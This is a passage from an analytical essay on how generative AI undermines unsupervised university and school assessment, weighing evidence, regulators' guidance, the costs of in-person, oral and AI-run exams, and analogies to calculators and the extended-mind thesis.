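Apart from the 2025 study that The Decoder cited against Karpathy, the recent evidence is mostly testimony from people who have to make these judgements. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, and Advance HE, a membership body for higher education, published a joint report in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026), the report found that current detectors do not reliably tell whether a student has used AI. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (McVitty, 2026) sums up the report's conclusion on detection as "a dead-end strategy".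 The project consisted mainly of discussions with students and staff, so it produced no new measurements of error rates.

Ofqual allows exam boards to use AI detection tools, but only as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants", because they produce both false positives and false negatives. If a tool flags a student's work, a teacher might, for instance, ask the student to explain it face to face. That makes sense, but the conversation is itself a small unaided test, and planning one for everybody would be simpler. Disputes about such cases have already reached the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombuds service for students in England and Wales, which describes some of them in *OIA publishes a casework note and case summaries about artificial intelligence*.

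### A midterm at home and a final in the room

In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave a take-home midterm in an advanced welfare economics course. He had never done this in 34 years at Brown, but some students still could not face a classroom after a mass shooting on campus the previous December. The exam was closed-book, and students signed an academic integrity pledge.

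Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that 40 of the 86 students scored 100 and the average was 96. The average had ranged from 65 to 80 in earlier years, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. When his graders put the questions to ChatGPT, it gave a convoluted argument for a problem that has a much simpler proof. The same argument appeared in dozens of the exams.

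Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its grades did not roughly match the midterm's. Twenty-seven students did not take it. Gioino reports that all 27 dropped the course, while The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that 18 dropped it and nine did not turn up. Of the 59 who took the final, 19 failed. The average grade on the final was the lowest in the history of the course.

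| | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At home | In person |
| Time | Unlimited | Three hours |
| Students | 86 | 59 |
| Average score | 96 | 48.6 |
| Highest score | 100, by 40 students | 95 |

The clearest sign of a problem with the midterm is that it placed the student who did best on the final in the bottom half of the class. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that this student scored 95 on both exams, which was the highest mark on the final. The median on the midterm was 98, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026).

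Of the 27 students who left, 22 (81%) had scored 100 on the midterm, compared with 18 (31%) of the 59 who stayed. Some students may have left because they couldn't face an exam in a classroom, but that doesn't explain why so many of those who left had perfect scores.

The gap between 96 and 48.6 does not measure how much students cheated, though. The blog post *No! You're saying students cheat?* quotes Serrano as saying that the take-home format gave students "unlimited time", which would have raised honest scores too. AI was also probably not the only source of help, since The Brown Daily Herald reports that students who often studied together handed in identical exams, with points lost on the same questions.

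The low scores on the final are harder to interpret than the high scores on the midterm. Enrolment was about triple the usual, and Serrano wonders whether students signed up because the syllabus promised take-home exams. If so, the class may have been weaker or less committed than earlier ones, which could explain much of the poor result on the final. A weaker class cannot explain the high midterm scores, though, because it should do worse on a harder exam. Some students may also have learned less because they relied on AI during the term, or because of the shooting. No comparison group took the midterm in person, so nobody can separate these causes.

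Serrano had very strong evidence that many students cheated but much weaker evidence against any one of them, because an honest student can also find a convoluted proof or score 100. When he reported this, university administrators told him to report each case individually, which he called "ridiculous". An investigation has to be fair to each student, but few professors could build dozens of separate cases. The final exam gave Serrano grades he could trust without having to accuse anyone.

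### Evidence from many courses

Unsupervised tests used to work better than the Brown case suggests. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic moved courses online, nearly 2,000 students took some exams in person under supervision and others online without it. Their scores on the two kinds of exam were highly correlated. Students could already cheat by looking things up or calling a friend, but they had no chatbot to answer every question.

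The Decoder also describes a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas research university. In courses with many writing and programming assignments, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and was 16 points larger in courses with a lot of homework than in courses that relied more on supervised exams. General grade inflation should have affected both kinds of course, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But some instructors may have allowed AI, and higher grades in their courses would not be a sign of cheating.

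This fits the studies by Rismanchian and colleagues and by Strömberg and colleagues, in which results improved on unsupervised work and declined under supervision. But that pattern alone does not prove that homework has stopped being a useful measure of skill. If AI added ten points to everyone's homework, the marks would still rank the students correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when AI adds 50 points for some students and none for others. A direct test would check whether homework marks predict the same students' exam marks less well than they did before chatbots. The Chinese results of Strömberg and colleagues suggest that they do, because the students who lost most in exams were getting high marks for homework.

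Teachers report something similar in their classes. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, another economist at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald that he now sees "perfect performance" on homework and "poor performance" on tests. His colleague Sylvia Kuo has seen exam scores fall in the last year, in a course whose exams have stayed roughly the same for more than a decade.

### Does the prospect of a test change how students work?

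A course that grades homework rewards students for using AI. Suppose homework counts for 40% of the grade and the exam for 60%. A student who does the homework without AI scores 80 on it and 65 on the exam, for a total of 71. A student who has AI do it scores 100 and then 50, for a total of 70. The first student has done far more work for one extra point. If only the exam counts, the two students get 65 and 50, so the one who did the homework finishes 15 points ahead.

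Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist at Berkeley, gives this as one of his reasons for no longer grading homework. In Tom's Hardware's *Fields Medal-winning UC Berkeley professor ends graded homework due to AI cheating*, published in October 2026, he says that grading for correctness "just adds a huge incentive" to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". He cannot tell which students use it, but he has noticed that average scores rise a lot in online exams. He now grades mainly through in-person exams without electronic devices. Serrano has also stopped counting weekly homework towards the grade, and Pakzad-Hurson has reduced its weight.

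These changes remove a reason to cheat, but it is less clear that they make students practise unaided. Several earlier findings suggest that a test alone is not enough.

The Chinese students studied by Strömberg and colleagues sat closed-book exams every month and had entrance exams ahead of them. It is hard to imagine a stronger incentive to learn to work unaided, yet most of the AI users appeared to outsource their homework. The Turkish students in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues had a graded exam after each practice session, and those with a plain chatbot still used it as a crutch. More students might have relied on AI in these ways without the exams, but neither study compared students who expected an unaided test with students who did not.

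The students in Turkey also did not notice that they had learned less. The 15-point loss in the example above only deters students who expect it. People tend to overrate rereading as a way to study, so a student can take an exam seriously and still prepare badly.

Cheating is not always a calculated choice. Kuo told The Brown Daily Herald that students in misconduct cases have usually not studied and are panicking. Brown's associate dean for the academic code described cheating as a split-second decision under pressure. Lowering the stakes does not guarantee honest work either. Kuo grades homework on effort and still suspects that students use AI for it. Ofqual warns that high stakes tempt students to cheat, but also that students may see using AI as acceptable when the stakes are very low.

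Serrano's class is a small example of an incentive that came too late. After the midterm, students knew that the final would be in person and had weeks to prepare, but the 59 who sat it still averaged 48.6. Students who have fallen behind may not be able to catch up even with a strong incentive, so a class probably needs to know about an unaided test from the start of the course.

Frequent tests should help more than a single distant one, because the student doesn't have to look far ahead. Stanford's Civic, Liberal, and Global Education programme, which all first-year students take, is moving in this direction. The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026) reports that students will take reading quizzes in class and write essays with pen and paper. The programme made the change after students suggested ways to assess what they know. "Demand" in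 the headline overstates these suggestions, but students did ask for tests they could not hand to an AI.

Supervised tests without AI benefit students who plan to work honestly, because classmates cannot use AI to gain an advantage. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes English students who felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable route to a good grade, even when they doubted that it would help them learn. Others were frustrated that their universities did not seem able to tell AI's work from a person's. Supervised tests would help these students even if the tests changed nobody's study habits.

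Weekly quizzes also give students practice, which helps even when the quizzes are ungraded, so the case for them does not depend on the incentive.

Other American universities have acted mainly to protect academic integrity. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put a supervisor in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams under an honour code. Stanford began to allow supervised exams the same year. The University of Chicago's law school is piloting a ban on devices in its core first-year classes, according to Svrluga, so it is changing its lessons as well as its tests.

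### What the English regulators require

The most widely reported intervention came on 11 November 2026, when the Office for Students and Advance HE published their report and guidance for universities. They had spoken to more than 300 people at over 120 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives. Participants described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of people who worked unaided. Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the two bodies, write that many courses have made their high-stakes assessments robust, but that students can complete others with AI without showing the knowledge or skill being assessed.

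In the Guardian's summary of the advice, universities "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations". Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) was more cautious in its text than in its headline, saying that the regulator was urging universities to consider such a return. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a passage about the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments.

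According to Rust, the regulator holds that secure approaches designed to prevent the use of AI "will often be the most effective". It also supports assessments that integrate AI responsibly and reflect how people apply their knowledge in practice. The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) calls the document "effective practice guidance" and says participants had asked how the existing conditions of registration apply to AI.

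Universities must therefore still assess students reliably, and the regulator presumes that secure assessment will often be the best way to do it. EconoTimes reports that if a university fails to meet the requirements, the regulator could impose conditions on its registration, fine it, or suspend its access to student support funding or grants. These penalties are for breaking the existing rules, not for declining to hold closed-book exams. But a university that still relies on unsupervised essays would probably have to explain how it knows who wrote them.

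Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy and delivery, has gone further in public, calling for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". But one provost told Times Higher Education that in-person exams are a poor response to AI (*Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026).

The Office for Students' position is also more flexible than the sixth premise. Secure assessment includes presentations, practical work and performances as well as written exams. West Point's students sat their supervised economics final on computers. A test needs to keep AI out of reach, but it can allow some devices. Banning devices is the simplest way for one teacher to do this, but a university that has locked-down computers can use those instead.

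In an August 2026 report from the British think tank Policy Exchange, the neuroscientist Phil Newton called on universities to end unsupervised remote exams immediately. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from freedom of information requests to 120 universities. About 78% relied on remote online exams for summative assessment, and only 10% used online supervision for all such exams. About a third of the policies for these exams did not mention generative AI.

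The requests date from 2024, so universities may have changed their practices since, though 70% planned to continue with unsupervised online exams. MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026) reports that the think tank Policy Exchange thinks these exams already fail to meet regulatory requirements. The Office for Students has not said this about the whole format. Policy Exchange also cites the national exam that replaced university law schools' own exams for aspiring solicitors in 2021. That change shows what can happen when a profession wants a more consistent standard than universities provide, but it came before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to AI.

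For schools, Ofqual's advice note of April 2026 explains how an existing duty, to take all reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, applies to AI, and does "not create new regulatory requirements". Under the note, exam boards should consider how long students have, whether anyone supervises them, and whether they have devices with internet access. Ofqual adds that tighter controls can distort what a test measures, and that close attention to AI cheating may leave moderators less time for their other work. If no proportionate measure would protect an assessment, the board may need to remove or replace it.

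In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, wrote that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English qualifications, which students usually take at 18. Bauckham did not say what the changes would be, or that exams would replace all coursework. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that he has promised "far, far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in new and reformed qualifications.

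The letter also covers devices that could bring AI into the exam hall. Some calculators now contain a camera and generative AI, and glasses with built-in AI can supply answers without the teacher noticing. Bauckham asked exam boards to explain by 30 November how they were responding to wearable devices, and he expects them to train exam supervisors to spot these devices before the summer 2027 exams.

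## What do no-device exams cost, and who bears the cost?

The seventh premise is that the gains from device-free work exceed its costs. Universities bear some of these costs, in staff hours and rooms. Others fall on particular students, such as those who are disabled, write in a second language, live far from campus or have jobs. All students lose out if exams replace work that takes longer than two hours.

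### Students who read or write slowly

American universities often hold handwritten exams in lined booklets called blue books. Critics quoted in Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) say that these exams put multilingual writers and many disabled students at a massive disadvantage. In *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT*, Sarofian-Butin (2025) says that 10% of college students have a learning disability and that the stress of such exams impairs the performance of 10% to 35% of students. In a class of 200, that is 20 students with a learning disability and 20 to 70 impaired by stress, with some in both groups. Neither figure shows how many marks these students lose.

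Much of the loss probably comes from the time limit. Suppose an exam takes a typical student an hour, and one student reads and writes at 60% of the usual speed. That student completes 60% of the exam in an hour, completes 75% with 25% extra time, and needs 100 minutes to finish. If everyone has two hours, the slower student can finish without having to produce a diagnosis or sit in a separate room. Few courses aim to measure speed, so a generous limit loses little, but it occupies the room and the supervisors for twice as long.

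The burden of handwriting is easier to avoid. A reader who commented on Sarofian-Butin's article works at a British university that runs computer exams for hundreds of students at once, with software that blocks AI and the internet. A literal "no devices" rule would forbid these exams and deprive a blind student of a screen reader.

Exam accommodations still take work. *One Solution to Addressing Assessment Logistical Problems* (Downey, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer testing centre at the University of California, Riverside, that set aside one of its 29 machines for students who needed extra time and sent students who needed anything else to another office. The larger centre at the University of Illinois has full-time staff who process accommodation letters.

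Take-home work is not fair to these students either. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards at British universities, finds that international students, those with English as a second language and neurodivergent students are disproportionately at risk of being wrongly accused of using AI. Some participants knew students who deliberately added mistakes to make their work look human. A supervised exam removes most of this suspicion.

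Equity can be an argument for or against no-device exams. Woon writes in *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI* that Oxford and Cambridge are moving towards more inclusive assessment to reduce awarding gaps, the differences in grades between groups of students. But coursework could now widen some gaps, because some students can pay for better AI. Josh Freeman of the Office for Students made this point in a November 2026 webinar, according to Turner's *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (2026).

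### Students who cannot come to the exam

Axios reports that more than half of students now take at least one online course. Fixed exam times can be hard even for students on campus. Downey and colleagues write that evening exams are difficult for many Riverside students because they commute, have jobs or look after family.

At Riverside's testing centre, students choose an exam time over several days and sit beside students from other courses. In two quarters, the centre gave more than 6,000 exams to about 1,800 students from eight computer science courses. The flexibility had limits, because students put off booking until the Friday slots were full, while many Monday slots stayed empty.

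Students in another city need a testing centre near them. *Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility* (Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that Illinois set up three computers in Chicago for engineering students on internships there. Other students have to use whatever centre they can find, often at their own expense.

| Testing centre | Fee for a two-hour exam | Ten exams |
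|---|---|---|
| Michigan State University's *Proctoring Services* | $20 | $200 |
| Washington State University's *Proctoring Fees* | $25, plus $7 a year | $257 |
| University of Oregon's *Proctoring Services* | $30 | $300 |

Ten exams is a midterm and a final in each of five courses. The fees don't include travel or time off work. Weekly quizzes, which cost a student on campus almost nothing, would be the most expensive format for a remote student. A university can pay instead. The University of Illinois' proctoring service is free to use because two of the university's colleges cover the cost, according to its *Computer-Based Proctoring* page.

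The other reply is to supervise students at home through a camera. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* argues that universities can secure remote exams by combining identity checks, online supervision, locked-down software and human review. The association represents the digital assessment industry, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion. A camera also shows less than a supervisor in the room can see, and it raises privacy problems. Some students, though, could not take a supervised exam any other way.

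### Staff hours for a course of 200

Staff in the QAA's discussions worried most about workload. *The Perfect Storm* reports that marking a portfolio of drafts takes longer than marking a final essay, and that oral exams for a whole cohort generally take longer than reading its essays. Universities also struggle to find rooms large enough for in-person exams. The report draws on discussions and reviews of universities, and does not measure the hours staff spend on assessment.

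This rough estimate of staff time is for a course that runs once a year with 200 students. Suppose a marker needs 20 minutes for an essay, project or exam script, and one minute for a short quiz. Preparation takes 10 hours, or 40 for a bank of questions that a computer can mark. The handwritten exam lasts two hours. Five people supervise the main hall for two and a half hours, including setting up, and a sixth spends three and a half hours with 20 students who have extra time. Each oral exam lasts 20 minutes, plus five minutes for notes and changing over between students.

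The Illinois centre gives a rough idea of how much staff time it takes to supervise computer-marked exams. It runs about 90,000 exams a semester with four full-time staff and about 60 students, who each work at least six hours a week. Assuming a 15-week semester and a 40-hour week for the full-time staff, that comes to at least 7,800 hours, or 5.2 minutes per exam.

| Format | Preparation | Supervising or questioning | Marking | Total hours |
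|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | 10 | 0 | 67 | 77 |
| One handwritten exam | 10 | 16 | 67 | 93 |
| Ten short paper quizzes in class | 10 | 0 | 33 | 43 |
| Four computer-marked exams | 40 | 69 | 0 | 109 |
| One oral exam, one examiner | 10 | 83 | 0 | 93 |
| One oral exam, two examiners | 10 | 167 | 0 | 177 |
| Project with three 10-minute check-ins | 10 | 100 | 67 | 177 |

Replacing the essay with a handwritten exam adds only 16 hours, because most of the work is marking, which the essay needed too. Keeping the essay and adding the exam takes 170 hours. These totals depend heavily on marking speed. If marking a script takes 10 minutes instead of 20, the handwritten exam falls to 59 hours, while the oral exam stays at 93.

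Exams also save staff some of the work of handling suspected AI misconduct, which one participant in the QAA's discussions called "enormously time-consuming". If staff suspect 10 of the 200 students and each case takes three hours, the cases take 30 hours, nearly twice as long as supervising the exam.

The table leaves out rooms. Downey and colleagues write that Riverside's classrooms are usually just big enough for the class, so students taking an exam there would sit close enough to read each other's answers. The testing centre avoids this by having students take the exam at different times. It seats up to 26 people per slot and aims to fill no more than 70% of the places, so a course of 200 would need 11 slots. If each slot lasts an hour and has two supervisors, that is 22 hours of staff time per exam. Riverside equipped the centre with computers from old teaching labs, but a university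 without spare computers would have to buy them.

The table also leaves out class time. Ten quizzes of 10 minutes take 100 minutes of lessons, though students also learn from them. Class time is the main resource that solving problems in class every week uses.

### What a closed room leaves out

A history student writing a research essay over five weeks picks a question, finds sources, discovers that two of them disagree, changes the argument and rewrites the opening. In a two-hour exam, the same student can show what they remember and how well they organise it at speed. Both abilities are worth having, but doing well in the exam is poor evidence that a student can research and revise an essay.

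Myers (2025) writes in *Old-fashioned methods to circumvent student overuse of AI* that handwritten exams "reward fast recall and structured writing under pressure". The Axios article reports the objection that a single timed draft shows a student's rushed thoughts, when writing is a process of revision. Steven Krause of Eastern Michigan University joked, "Why don't we just have them write with chisels?", and Dan Melzer of the University of California, Davis, thinks that relying on blue books makes teachers look like dinosaurs.

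Krause also thinks the fear of cheating is overstated, since an experienced teacher who knows the students should notice that AI writing "just sounds off". But *The Perfect Storm* cites a 2024 study at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers in five undergraduate modules. 94% went undetected, and the answers scored half a grade higher on average than real students' work. Knowing the students might help in a seminar of 15 but not in a lecture course of 200. The objection about revision is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how common cheating is.

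Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said in response to the Office for Students' November 2026 guidance that returning to in-person exams would be the "worst thing" universities could do, Times Higher Education reported. According to Turner, Coate was talking about exams "as a whole-institution approach" and was "hugely disappointed" that the regulator had listed them as a possibly secure method. Freeman replied that the regulator sets a framework and does not tell universities exactly what to do.

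With that qualification, Coate and the regulator agree more than the headlines suggest. Coate's position is weaker on security, because a supervised exam is far harder to hand to an AI than an essay written at home, even if it isn't perfectly secure.

Rust instead defends coursework as formative assessment, which can help students learn even where it no longer certifies what they know. Rust expects some lecturers to welcome having no coursework to mark, but considers it a mistake to throw away decades of progress for the sake of AI-proofing. The hours in the table suggest that dropping coursework is tempting, because a department that drops the essay and keeps only the exam saves 77 hours a year.

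If coursework no longer counts toward the grade, teachers may spend less lesson time on choosing a question or restructuring a draft, and students would have less reason to do either well. English schools face a similar choice as Ofqual scrutinises coursework more closely.

The obvious reply is to combine exams with long projects. Another reader of Sarofian-Butin's article describes degrees in which in-person exams count for about half of the final assessment and semester-long dissertations for most of the rest. This preserves long projects, but it leaves about half of the grade open to AI use unless somebody questions the students about their dissertations.

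### Cameras, glasses and calculators

A room without phones may still contain AI, because some glasses and calculators now include it. In June 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator warned that it had to move "really fast" on smart glasses and similar technology (Kenney, 2026, *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*). A ban on phones in schools should make exam rules easier to enforce, but it does not cover the glasses or calculators that students need.

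Some precautions are cheap. Riverside students put away their phones, take off earbuds, watches, hats and hoods, and use the calculator on the exam computer. Two supervisors work in each slot, so that one can deal with a problem while the other keeps watching. Universities that let students take an exam on different days also need several versions of each question, because students who take it early could tell the others what to expect.

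Glasses are harder to ban, because many students cannot read the exam paper without them. Hearing aids that connect to a phone raise the same difficulty. Universities will need a way to check such devices without treating disabled students as suspects. Supervising exams will probably become somewhat more expensive as the devices get smaller and cheaper. A student who cheats this way still has to do it in front of a supervisor, which is much riskier than pasting an essay question into a chatbot at home.

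### Oral exams

In an oral exam, a teacher can ask a student to explain a step or defend a choice. Gecker (2026), in *'You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam'*, describes a biomedical engineering course at Cornell University with 70 students. Each student hands in written problems and then answers questions for 20 minutes, so each round takes about 23 hours. The professor, Chris Schaffer, shares the work with teaching assistants, who no longer mark the written problems. Another Cornell engineering course gives each of its 180 students a four-minute mock interview, which takes 12 hours.

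eCampusOntario, a Canadian teaching resource, advises instructors to set aside half-days for oral exams and not to expect to get much else done. It adds that the burden is probably not very different from marking papers. The estimate for 200 students agrees, provided there is only one examiner. Marking can wait until the evening or move to the following week, however, while 200 conversations need 200 appointments.

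Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, propose oral exams ("vivas") for only a sample of students. Questioning 20 students from a class of 200 would take about 8 hours, compared with 83 for the whole class. If half the class had used AI to write their essays, about 10 of the 20 would have done so, and the teacher would learn how widespread the problem was. The possibility of being questioned might also deter some students. But the sample would not show whether any of the other 180 students deserved their grades.

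Fairness is a common worry about oral exams, since each student gets different questions and examiners differ. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a British clinical exam for doctors in which examiner strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Graders of written work differ too. In another study they cite, 28 graders used the same criteria to mark introductory programming work, and their marks hardly agreed. Having examiners follow a strict script makes oral exams more consistent but limits the follow-up questions that make them useful.

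Some students also find oral exams frightening. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell staff to run them, told Gecker that it helps to explain the format beforehand and begin with easy questions. Several of Schaffer's students told a reporter that they were nervous at first but came to prefer the oral exam, though they may not be representative of the class.

### When an AI asks the questions

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a final exam held by AI in a business course at New York University. Over two terms, 73 students talked to a voice program about their own projects and a case from the course. Three AI models then marked each transcript separately, read each other's reasons and revised their marks. Marking cost less than a dollar per exam, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the conversations. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate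 that two human examiners would have cost about $750 for the first 36 students.

The first version worked badly. It often asked several questions at once and interrupted students who had paused to think. When told to choose one of eight cases at random, it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams. Before the second term, the researchers moved the random choice into ordinary code, replaced the voice and added a check for multiple questions.

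| Students who agreed or reported that | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| The exam tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| The AI felt like a fair examiner | 33% | 56% |
| The exam was more stressful than a written one | 83% | 63% |
| They would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |

Between 30 and 32 students answered each survey, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Stress fell considerably as the program improved, but most students still preferred writing. One international student said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Some students with anxiety, though, found the AI less stressful than an ordinary exam. A single format will not suit everybody, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend flexible pacing, an ungraded practice run and a text version.

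In the first term, all three models gave the same mark on 29% of the ratings before they compared their assessments and on 74% afterwards. This shows consistency, but the models could be making the same mistakes, as AI models often do. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they have not shown the marks to be as valid as those of a well-run human oral exam. The students also took the exam at home, and the researchers acknowledge that having them record themselves on video cannot fully prevent another AI from giving them answers.

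Challen and Zilles dealt with the last problem by having students type their answers to an AI examiner in a supervised computer exam. The AI that talks to the student has no access to the model answers, so it can't give them away. A second AI, which the student never sees, marks the replies and chooses the next question. A 20-minute exam covers three topics and costs about 25 cents.

The researchers tested the system on 11 simulated students, six of whom tried to trick it. They invented a scientific procedure as the topic, because an AI playing an ignorant student might otherwise reveal knowledge of a real one. After revisions, all 11 got the expected grades. The researchers then used the system in a course with 11 real students, and the transcripts showed that the marking needed to give credit only for the student's own ideas, not the AI's. Eleven students are too few to justify using the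 system for a degree, but a supervised room with an AI examiner might eventually make assessment by conversation affordable in large courses.

### Check-ins and quizzes

In a supervised check-in, a student explains a project while it is still under way. Ireland's Higher Education Authority (HEA, 2025) recommends pairing written reflections, which AI can easily produce, with something a teacher can test, such as oral questions, supervised demonstrations or problem solving in class. The University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’* describes two human resource management courses in which students present their response to a fictional company's staffing problem and then answer questions about it.

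Check-ins preserve long assignments better than any other option, but they are expensive, and some students dislike them. Students told the QAA that assessment of their process could feel like a check on whether they had cheated. Staff worried about a "surveillance culture" in which students felt assessed in almost every class. Leaving some check-ins ungraded would help, because students could then admit to being stuck.

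Frequent short quizzes are the cheapest format in the table, and they give students practice as well as a grade. Downey and colleagues cite a study that found students who took frequent short tests during the term did better on the final exam than those who took a few longer ones. They also cite evidence that students prefer shorter, more frequent tests and find them less stressful. The UC Riverside centre also offers second-chance exams, which let struggling students revisit material they missed.

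These findings don't contradict the QAA's warning about constant assessment, because a ten-minute quiz worth 2% of the grade worries students less than having a teacher inspect every draft. Quizzes would still wear students out if all five of their courses held them every week. A course can count only the best eight of ten quizzes, so that a student who misses one because of illness or a work shift doesn't need to apply for an exception. Quizzes can only cover tasks that take a few minutes, so they can't replace a research project.

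### Costs that design can reduce

Universities can avoid most of the harm from handwriting, and much of the harm from time limits, by using offline computers and setting exams short enough to finish with time to spare. Sharing a testing centre between courses spreads the cost of rooms and supervisors, and opening it at weekends helps students with jobs. These measures take money at the start, but the cost per exam falls as more courses use the centre.

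Other burdens would remain even at a well-funded university. A student who lives three hours away has to travel or take a less secure exam at home. Some students will perform worse whenever someone is judging them, and extra time doesn't fix that. A 20-minute oral exam takes 20 minutes of a human examiner's time for every student.

Long projects are the hardest to protect because nobody can supervise them from start to finish. If a student spends 40 hours on a project and has three 10-minute check-ins, the teacher sees slightly more than 1% of the work. Good questions can show whether the student understands the result, but not who had the idea.

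A course could keep both kinds of work by combining ten quizzes with a project and a single 10-minute check-in. On the same assumptions, that takes about 153 hours for 200 students, twice as long as the take-home essay alone. A university that cannot pay for the extra hours will probably drop the project, and its students will miss out on learning to do one.

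## Would the time be better spent learning to work with AI?

Some critics think device-free work would teach the wrong skills even if it took little time. They argue that graduates will have AI wherever they work, so schools should teach students to use it well and test the student and the AI together, just as employers judge accountants on work done with spreadsheets.

The objection draws on the history of the pocket calculator, which many parents and teachers expected to ruin arithmetic skills, and on a philosophical theory that a dependable tool can be part of a person's mind. If the theory is right, a test without the tool examines only part of the person.

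### What calculators did to arithmetic

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in school mathematics in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) read the two reviews as showing that calculators improved students' skills instead of eroding them.

Ellington's results depended on whether students also had calculators in the test. When they did, their calculating and problem solving improved. When they had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, though the calculators did not hold them back. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided competence, because in the others the calculator can do the arithmetic. The results of those tests are better evidence that calculators did no harm than that they helped.

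Hembree and Dessart found one exception in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten and still learning written multiplication and division. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to weaken the average student's basic skills. One bad result among many grades may be chance, but it is what we would expect if a tool does the most harm while children are learning the skill it replaces.

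### What a calculator leaves to the student

Suppose a jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. A student who thinks that undoing the discount means adding 20% will type 80 × 1.2, and the calculator will correctly give 96. The right method is 80 ÷ 0.8, which gives £100. The question mostly tests whether the student can choose the right method. A calculator leaves that choice to the student, but a chatbot given a photo of the question supplies both the method and the answer.

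Karpathy's point that AI is more fallible than a calculator matters less and less for school problems, which current AI rarely gets wrong. But as AI improves, it does more of the task, which makes it less like a calculator in that respect.

Satellite navigation may be a closer comparison, because it chooses the route and the driver only follows. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. The follow-up tested only 13 people, so the evidence is weak at best. Salazar-Gómez and Sarma (2025), in *AI in Education*, suggest that newcomers to a city set the map to keep north at the top, so that it still helps them but they have to work out which way to turn.

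In the Turkish school experiment, as in Ellington's studies of calculators used only in lessons, students practised with a tool and took the exam without it. Calculators did no harm under those conditions, but the plain chatbot lowered exam scores. The chatbot that gave hints did not lower them, so the calculator analogy works better for AI that leaves the student something to do.

Margondai and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they call a hypothesis with limited support. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over composing thoughts. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding is little reassurance for schools, because most of these people learned to read and calculate long before they owned a computer,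 and people whose memory is failing may stop using one.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

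They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

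If AI is like Otto's notebook, an exam without it resembles taking the notebook away and asking him for directions. Clark and Chalmers also think children's brains develop in ways that complement the language and other aids they grow up with. Students raised with AI might likewise develop abilities that fit it, and a school that removes it could be preparing them for a world that no longer exists.

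In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers consider an objection similar to the case for unaided competence, that real thinking may be only what people can do anywhere with nothing but their own heads. They call this the "Naked Mind". They reply that portability matters because it makes a resource reliable, and that a tool can be reliable too. Even the brain temporarily loses abilities when a person is asleep or drunk. But they accept that the abilities people carry everywhere are of interest in their own right. Their theory is about what counts as thinking, so a school could accept it and still decide to build those abilities.

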